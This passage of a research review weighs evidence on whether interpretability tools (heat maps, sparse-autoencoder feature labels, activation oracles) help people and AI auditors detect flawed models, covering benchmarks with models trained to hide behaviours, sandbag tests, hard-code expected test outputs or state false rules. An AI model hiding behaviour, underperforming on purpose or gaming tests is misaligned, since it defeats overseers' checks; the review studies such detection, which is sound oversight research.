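*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested ideal heat maps alongside real ones. Participants, all with experience in machine learning, compared a sound model for detecting buses and trains with one that was flawed because the "bus or train" pictures in its training data really showed cars, vans and trucks.

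Participants studied 32 examples and then answered 15 questions about which model would do better, mostly on a particular image. Some groups saw heat maps only while studying the examples, and others saw them during the questions too.

| Correct choices | Maps with the examples only | Maps with examples and questions |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| GradCAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Ideal maps | 72.2% | 75.6% |

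People without maps chose correctly 67.8% of the time, and none of the differences from this figure is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A second task, in which people predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's answer, also showed no significant differences. In the first task, people chose between a flawed and a sound model shown together, so there is no separate false-alarm rate. The task doesn't need one as long as people don't favour one model from the start.

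This result does not show that even perfect explanations are useless. The published percentages are consistent with groups of only six people, since 67.8% is 61 of 90 answers, and a study that small could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 20 points or more. The ideal maps were also not ideal in the sense used earlier. They followed a simple code, in which images with the same right answer mostly had the same pattern of highlights. Participants had to decipher this code, which was not a true account of what the model does, and they interpreted it in very different ways.

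People's written descriptions of the models are more informative. Five of the twelve people with ideal maps mentioned that one model mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with one of the six people without maps and 12.5% of those with real maps. Im and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations helped people describe the models, but the results support this only for the ideal maps.

In the blurring task, five of six people without maps noticed that blurring didn't change the answer if the model had detected no bus or train beforehand. Only 12.5% of people with real maps mentioned this. Even in such small groups, a difference this large would rarely occur by chance. One participant with GradCAM maps thought the model had trouble with vehicles seen from certain angles. As with the apartment prices, the extra detail seems to have distracted people from something simple.

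### Were the tests unfair to the tools?

Defenders of attribution maps can argue that these experiments gave people the wrong task. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not what the model detected there. If a classifier has confused two breeds of dog, a bright patch on the ears doesn't show which breed it chose, and that is roughly what Shen and Huang asked people to work out. Maps did best in the first experiment in this section, where the flaw was reliance on the background, which a map can highlight.

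This argument is somewhat persuasive, and it would also explain why Nguyen and colleagues found that heat maps often highlighted the main object whether the label was right or wrong. But it implies that the maps can show only some kinds of flaw, and an overseer who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model can't know whether its flaw is one of them. The argument also can't explain why maps made people worse at guessing mistakes caused by the surroundings.

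A second objection is that people ignored the maps because they could judge the answers by eye. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that their participants could recognise the dogs, and that people might rely less on the labels in a field they don't know. The larger study's dog-breed results count against this objection. Most lay people can't tell similar breeds apart, so the participants had good reason to use the explanations, but their sensitivity didn't improve, and with some explanations they accepted more wrong labels.

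Perhaps the participants lacked the right expertise or enough practice. Radiologists train for years to read X-rays, whereas these participants got five practice questions in one study and 32 examples in another. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that each kind of explanation may need its own training. Only a small minority of participants were machine learning researchers, and none were examining a model they had built. So these experiments, like the HIVE experiments, can't rule out that trained experts benefit. Among the newer studies described earlier, expert dermatologists were no more accurate when an AI system explained its diagnosis, but their expertise was in skin disease rather than in reading explanations.

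The defence that participants needed more training would be stronger if its supporters said how much is enough. Otherwise they can answer any negative result by asking for more. One way to set a limit is to train people until they can use truthful ideal maps before testing the real ones. None of these experiments did this.

The choice of tools is another weak point. Casper and colleagues measured by computer whether 16 attribution methods highlighted the trigger in pictures that contained one. Most did little better than an edge detector, and some did worse. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the answer changes, beat the edge detector consistently on both networks. Occlusion has known weaknesses, such as trouble with very small or very large features, but none of the attribution experiments in this section tested it on people, so their results are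 not direct evidence about it. For visualisations, the competition showed that other methods could score higher than 49% on the same test.

Defenders can also point to successes outside image classification. Nguyen and colleagues list earlier experiments in which attributions helped people classify books and film reviews, spot fake reviews and predict dangerously low oxygen levels during surgery. They also cite a study of text tasks in which people did better because they accepted the AI system's answers more often, whether the answers were right or wrong, so the improvement did not come from better detection of errors. The other successes need to be checked for the same effect before they count as evidence that attributions help people catch mistakes.

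The evidence against attribution maps is fairly good for single answers. The measured gains in sensitivity are small or absent, and two experiments found that extra information made people worse. In a small experiment from 2026, heat maps and written explanations also didn't make students more accurate at visual puzzles. There is much less evidence about flaws in whole models, and it is mixed. Maps that highlighted a background may have helped, synthetic images helped people recognise some trojans when they knew where to look, and grouped errors helped 15 people describe real weaknesses. All these results concern image models that are small by current standards, so they don't show whether newer tools help people oversee language models.

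## What studies of feature labels and language models have found

Researchers have tested feature labels on people far less than they have tested heat maps. The human studies described below measure whether people understand a feature or like the software that displays it. None measures whether labels help people catch more flawed models without wrongly flagging more sound ones. Most of the scored evidence comes from AI auditors.

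### Human evidence on feature labels

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present SAEfarer in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. The tool ranks a text classifier's features, for instance by how often the classifier is wrong about texts that activate them. Five PhD students who already knew sparse autoencoders each spent 30 minutes exploring a model that sorts news articles into four topics, and then gave an interview. The researchers had not planted a flaw in the model, so there was no right answer to score the students against.

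The students had to work out what each feature meant from short snippets of text, and they asked to see whole articles. From the snippets alone, they couldn't tell whether a feature with a high error rate pointed to a weakness in the classifier or to a batch of mislabeled articles. In a scored test, that confusion would cause false alarms. Some students also found features they couldn't interpret, and one said the tool "will be limited by the quality of the SAEs".

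Reading features is also slow. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) asked 21 people to name what two features of an image model respond to, and then to predict how strongly parts of ten other pictures would activate each one. The features were easy ones (bare branches and water), but the task took 25 minutes on average. At that pace, one person would need about 1,280 hours for the 6,144 features in the SAEfarer session. The study also excluded people whose answers for both features were missing or very vague, which removes some of the evidence that features are hard to name.

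Language models can do some of this work. In *C²R* (2026), three people and GPT-5-mini used labels to predict when features would be active, and GPT-5-mini's predictions matched the people's 97.3% of the time. That figure may overstate GPT-5-mini's skill, since two judges who nearly always answer "inactive" will often agree even if neither is skilled. The correlation between the scores derived from people and from GPT-5-mini was 0.74. Deciding whether a text fits a label is a much narrower task than deciding whether a model is flawed.

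A label can also mislead when it fits the examples that activate a feature most strongly. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) checked labels by hand for features that had failed to respond to a sentence. In 92% of cases, the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, but the labels didn't reliably describe what the features did on other inputs. An overseer who sees no activity from a feature labelled "Russian politics" may therefore wrongly conclude that the model isn't processing the subject.

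Two other user studies from 2026 did not test whether labels help people detect flaws either. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) collected only subjective ratings from short sessions. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), people judged 128 decisions by an image-classifying system, but they gave each verdict before seeing the concept images for that decision, so the images could affect only their later rating of the system's performance.

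*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and separates the question of whether a label describes a feature correctly from the question of whether the feature is useful. There is good evidence that a label is correct if it predicts the feature's activity on difficult counterexamples and fits that feature better than similar ones. Good evidence of usefulness is a better result on a stated task than a matched method gets without the autoencoder. Features with sensible meanings can still perform worse than the matched method. In one benchmark, researchers tried to make a model answer in a chosen language. Autoencoder features scored 42.3 and a simple direction calculated from the model's activity scored 84.5, although the two methods acted on different layers.

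Human teams have also searched whole language models for planted flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, but that game had no clean models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave a team of auditors two models that secretly underperformed on tests and three clean ones. In the first phase, the team judged one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three clean ones. In the second phase, when it could also train the models, it judged two correctly.

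### People checking a language model's answers

An experiment on single answers shows how much a tool could help people detect errors. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 professionals 15 ChatGPT answers to questions from a critical thinking test. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis and a conclusion. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the analysis intact, so a careful reader could notice that the conclusion didn't match the analysis.

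The researchers grouped the answers by length and estimated how often people judged the answers in each group correctly. In the table, rejecting an answer counts as a flag.

| Length of answer | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% | 28.5% | −0.12 | +0.63 |
| Medium | 54.2% | 18.9% | 0.99 | +0.39 |
| Long | 30.7% | 20.5% | 0.32 | +0.66 |

People accepted most of the wrong answers that were short or long, and with short answers they couldn't tell right from wrong at all. The evidence that they did better with medium-length answers is weak, because there were only seven wrong answers, two or three at each length, and the medium-length ones may have been easier to catch. Showing different people the same answer at different lengths would settle this. Nobody saw an interpretability output, so the study provides a baseline but no information about labels.

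### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues compared many tools on the same 56 flawed models. Their AI auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under study in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. It audited each model 16 times in every set-up, for a total of about 11,600 audits. After each audit, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model checked whether any of them was right.

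The best tools were black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format, where it may reveal things it learned to hide in conversation. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. These tools helped only when a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts.

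| What the auditor had besides chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a prompt-writing helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from an automated tester called Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. The tool took the 50 most active features at each word, and a language model removed the words where the feature labels had no common theme. The labels did help on one of the models with a hidden scepticism about AI regulation. The auditor succeeded in 8 of 16 audits of that model with labels, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone, because labels about AI governance led it to ask about policy. But activation oracles raised the number of successes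 on the same model to 14, and two of the black-box tools each raised it to 15.

Whether interpretability tools helped also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered average success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

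#### Why good evidence didn't help

Some of the tools had revealed the hidden behaviours well when the researchers tested them without an auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons why this didn't lead to more successful audits.

The auditor never tried text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it without a helper. When it used prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

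Noisy output also distracted the auditor from better ideas. When the auditor read Petri's summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions as it did with chat alone, and in half of these audits it used the questions to pursue suspicions the summaries had raised, such as a drive for self-preservation. Honesty steering did more damage because it made models falsely admit to misbehaviour, so the auditor spent its time on false leads.

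Finally, the auditor sometimes saw relevant evidence but didn't think of the right explanation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. One of the feature labels, "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", was close to this, but the auditor went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding. The same thing happened without interpretability tools, when Petri's summaries explicitly described one model's growing enthusiasm and the auditor took it for flattery.

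These failures reflect the limits of one auditor as well as those of the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as auditors become more capable. They didn't include a condition with ideal explanations, which would have shown how much of the gap was due to the auditor.

#### One match in ten guesses

The scoring rule makes the success rates hard to interpret. An audit succeeded if any of the auditor's ten guesses was right, and wrong guesses were not penalised. Someone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name any ten without looking at the model and succeed 71% of the time, more often than the best tool. The auditor didn't have the list, but flattery and self-promotion are obvious guesses.

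AuditBench also can't measure a false-alarm rate, because it has no clean models. Adding some wouldn't be enough to test detection, since an auditor who must make ten guesses would accuse every clean model ten times. The auditor would also need to rate how likely each model is to be flawed before making any guesses. As it stands, a tool that only made the guesses more varied would raise the success rate without helping anyone tell flawed models from clean ones. Comparing the tools still has some value, since every set-up had ten guesses.

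### Whether the labels contain the answer

AuditBench can't show how often the labels lacked the necessary information and how often the auditor failed to use it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) directly examined what information labels contain. They trained 720 small language models to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a planted rule based on one to four of ten facts. Some models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to state a false rule confidently, and some were not trained to explain their decisions.

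An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the others. The table shows how many it got right.

| What the auditor saw | Models without explanations | Truthful models | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Also the model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Also sparse-autoencoder labels | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
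| Also feature attribution (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

The labels didn't help in any group. Attribution scores for the ten facts added roughly 4 to 6 points, although simply asking a truthful model for its reasons worked even better. Zhong and colleagues warn that a tool can look useful just because nobody tried asking the model. They prove a limit on how much any tool can add:

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

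Here I is the information the tool's output provides about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor can already learn from the examples and the model's explanation. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits. If I is 0.01, the gain is at most about 7 percentage points, and if I is zero, no auditor can gain anything.

Zhong and colleagues then tested, without the auditor, whether each tool's scores could separate facts that were in a model's rule from facts that weren't. The area under the ROC curve was above 0.79 for attribution and about 0.50 for the labels. A score of 0.50 is the same as guessing, so even a more capable auditor couldn't have done much with the label scores. The researchers also had an AI agent search for a better method for 25.5 hours. It tried 78 versions and improved on RelP by only one or two points.

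The models were small, their rules were artificially tidy, and the auditor had to predict decisions rather than detect a flaw. But tidy rules should be easier to find than real ones, so the labels' failure here suggests they may also fail with real rules.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested labels on behaviour that researchers had not planted. Their system, CHIVE, searches a model's replies for something odd and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was wrong in 26 of 30 replies about the range of numbers that a piece of code would produce. The code used the names "max" and "min" misleadingly. After CHIVE changed them to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 replies.

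Each test item was a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. The researchers had already run the edits, and they counted a claim as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by at most 15. An AI auditor read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could consult one of three tools up to five times: sparse-autoencoder labels, an activation oracle, or the text descriptions from a natural language autoencoder. The table shows the area under the ROC curve on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

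| Auditor | Conversation only | Labels | Activation oracle | Text descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.784 | 0.654 |

No tool helped any auditor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model under study. Changing how often Opus could consult a tool, or how much output it received, changed the area by between −0.012 and +0.004. The researchers also had another model, Claude Fable 5, spend a night improving the prompts for each tool. Opus 4.8 is much more capable than the auditor in AuditBench, so a weak auditor can't fully explain disappointing results. Some of the researchers had helped develop activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, so they had good reason to hope the tools would work.

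Because the test includes both true and false claims, it can also reveal a change of threshold. With the text descriptions, Opus judged 63% of the true claims correctly, down from 73% without them, and 81% of the false claims, up from 74%. If saying that an edit matters counts as a flag, sensitivity (d') went from 1.26 to 1.21 and the threshold (c) from +0.02 to +0.27. The descriptions mainly made Opus more reluctant to say that an edit would matter. A test with only false claims would have shown a 7-point improvement.

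The text descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. A language model found an explicit statement of the cause for 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the auditor could learn from the conversation.

Some clues were misleading. When a user asked Gemma about Twitch streamers without naming a channel, Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The text descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The auditor lowered its estimate that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32, but changing it did matter.

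#### Suggesting causes and choosing between them

Supporters of these tools often say they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which people then test in other ways. In CHIVE, the auditor is given a hypothesis and only has to judge whether it is right, so Karvonen and colleagues also examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older language models. Both models named the right cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, so the tool's suggestions weren't hard to think of.

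That seems to conflict with AuditBench, where the auditor had trouble finding the right hypothesis. The difference is that the auditor in AuditBench didn't know which behaviour to explain. Feature labels may still be useful for noticing a flaw that nobody suspects, but CHIVE doesn't test this. Planted flaws may also favour such tools, because they can leave traces unrelated to the prompt, whereas the causes in CHIVE are in the prompt.

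Another limitation of CHIVE, which Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, is that its questions don't require an interpretability tool. Anyone who can use the model can answer them by editing the prompt and seeing what happens. They matter as practice for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model privately recognised that it was being tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also concludes that current tools give AI auditors no clear gains, but it cites Karvonen and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

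### Accounts of the work and five AI auditors

The clearest measurements of false alarms come from Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which AI auditors checked restaurant recommendations. The recommendations came with no account of the work, a four-step summary, a longer account with a step for each of the customer's requirements, or a still longer one that added a claim that a requirement had been double-checked. That claim was false when the recommendation was wrong. The researchers used 19 tasks and analysed 4,551 verdicts.

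The auditors caught nearly all the errors with every kind of account. But they could always see the review that exposed the error, so the experiment can't show whether an account would help to hide a less visible error.

False alarms rose from 39% to 60% on average, but the change varied widely between auditors. The next table compares the results with no account to those with the most elaborate account.

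| Auditor | Reviews without restaurant names | Reviews with names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | No clear change |

Naming the restaurants removed many false alarms, but three of the five auditors still raised more of them as the accounts grew more elaborate. Length alone doesn't explain this, because without the names, Qwen rejected slightly more correct recommendations with the second-longest account (98%) than with the longest (96%). Chen and colleagues think that each claimed check gave the auditor one more thing to confirm, and that some auditors treated anything they couldn't confirm as wrong.

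Qwen's confidence scores did not help identify its mistakes. They averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. For Gemma, the averages were 75.6 and 91.3, so a person could at least recheck its less confident verdicts.

Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half the recommendations are wrong, a detailed account is worth including only when a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. With their rates, a miss would have to be more than 700 times as bad if only 2% of the recommendations were wrong.

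### Can AI auditors stand in for people?

AI auditors let researchers repeat a test exactly because they start every audit with no memory of the last one, whereas a person who has learned which flaw a model contains can't audit it again. They also make it practical to run many more audits. At two hours per audit, the length of a SAEfarer session, the 11,600 audits in AuditBench would take people about 23,000 hours, or more than eleven years of full-time work for one person. If an organisation already uses AI auditors to check its models, tests on AI auditors also provide direct evidence about its oversight.

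But running one AI auditor many times can measure that auditor very precisely without showing how much overseers differ. Each of the two Claude Opus versions changed its verdict between repeated runs in only about 1% of the cases that Chen and colleagues tested. The result can also depend on which auditor is used. In CHIVE, text descriptions seriously harmed Gemini's judgments but did almost no harm to those of the other two auditors, and it isn't obvious which of the three is most like a person.

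People and AI auditors also seem to make different errors. The auditors in the restaurant experiment were far too ready to reject, with an average c between −0.94 and −1.59, depending on the account. The people who checked ChatGPT's answers were too ready to accept them, with a c between +0.39 and +0.66, and so were the people Pafla and colleagues tested. The contrast is only suggestive because the tasks were different, but studying explanations with these AI auditors alone could lead researchers to focus on false alarms when misses may be the greater danger with people.

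AI auditors also differ from people in attention and trust. An AI auditor can read 50 feature labels for every word of a text, while a person would soon start to skim. A person may come to trust a tool over several weeks, which AI auditors that start afresh each time can't do. A person may also accept a label because a respected colleague wrote it, and nobody has shown that these auditors do the same. AI auditors aren't always diligent, though, since the one in AuditBench often didn't use its text completion tool.

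A tool that doesn't help a strong AI auditor may still help people. Opus 4.8 could infer a good deal from the conversation alone, so the text descriptions often repeated what it had already inferred, but a person might have learned something from them. Karvonen and colleagues found a hint of this when they trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones.

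Social scientists have tried replacing human participants with language models. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. In the largest comparison, covering 156 published experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. However, up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people were significant in the models' answers. Models also tend to exaggerate effect sizes and to vary less than people do. These figures may not apply to AI auditors, because most of the models were imitating human participants, while an auditor just does the task. Still, they are a reason for caution when an AI auditor appears to benefit from a tool.

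An AI auditor can agree closely with people and still misjudge how much feature labels help them. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an analysis based on them was off by about 30%. This can happen when errors are concentrated where they matter most. Suppose people flag 60 of 100 flawed models both with and without feature labels. Without the labels, an AI auditor gives the same verdicts as people, but with them it flags 20 more models. It agrees with people in 90% of cases, but its results show a benefit of 20 percentage points that people don't get.

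For now, AI auditors are most useful for choosing which tools to test with people and for catching mistakes in the study materials before participants see them. A tool that helps no AI auditor is a poor candidate for an expensive human study, though it might still help people.

### An experiment that pairs people with AI auditors

To find out how far people and AI auditors agree, researchers could have both groups judge the same flawed and clean models. They would randomly assign some participants in each group to receive feature labels. All participants would otherwise see the same instructions and output, rate how likely each model is to be flawed, and describe any flaw they suspect. The AI auditors should come from several developers. The test models should be new, because an AI auditor may have read about AuditBench during its training. Hullman and colleagues raise the same concern about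 well-known psychology experiments.

The aim is to compare what the labels do for each group, and not just how often the verdicts agree. The regression for yes/no verdicts described earlier can do this with the following additional terms, along with terms for how people and AI auditors differ without the tool:

k × tool × AI + m × tool × flawed × AI

"AI" is 1 for an AI auditor and 0 for a person. k is how much more the tool changes an AI auditor's readiness to flag any model than it changes a person's, and m is how much more it raises an AI auditor's d' than a person's. If both are close to zero, the AI auditors respond to the tool as people do.

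Showing that m is close to zero requires a large equivalence test. If researchers would accept a difference of up to 0.25 in d', they would need about 4,000 human judgments, with 1,000 of flawed models and 1,000 of clean ones in each of the two conditions. This assumes that AI verdicts cost nothing and that the tool helps equally with every flaw. Testing one tool isn't enough either, since the AI auditors might match people on it by luck. It would be more convincing if the AI auditors ranked four or five tools in the same order of usefulness as people did. With four tools, the chance of a complete match by luck is 1 in 24.

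AI verdicts can still be useful if the match is imperfect. Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, which uses a smaller human sample to correct a larger AI one. In its simplest form:

estimated effect on people = AI effect on the extra models + average of (human effect − AI effect) on the shared models

The effect here is how much the tool changes the share of overseers who flag a model, calculated separately for flawed and clean models. Suppose labels raise AI auditors' hit rate by 15 percentage points on 240 flawed models that no person has judged. On 24 other flawed models that both people and AI auditors judged, labels raise the AI hit rate by 14 points and the human hit rate by 6. The correction is the difference between those two gains, −8 points, so the estimated benefit for people is 15 − 8 = 7 points.

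How much precision this adds depends on whether the tool helps people and AI auditors with the same flaws. If the effects vary equally in both groups and have a correlation of r across flaws, then with n shared models and N extra ones:

variance of the calibrated estimate / variance with people alone = n / N + 2(1 − r)

With 24 shared models, 240 extra ones and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is 0.5, so the calibrated estimate is as precise as a human study with 48 flaws. With a correlation of 0.5, the ratio is 1.1, and the researchers would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the AI verdicts. They should choose the shared models at random from the full set, because a correction based on easy flaws may be wrong for hard ones. They would also need new human data whenever they changed the tool or the AI auditor.
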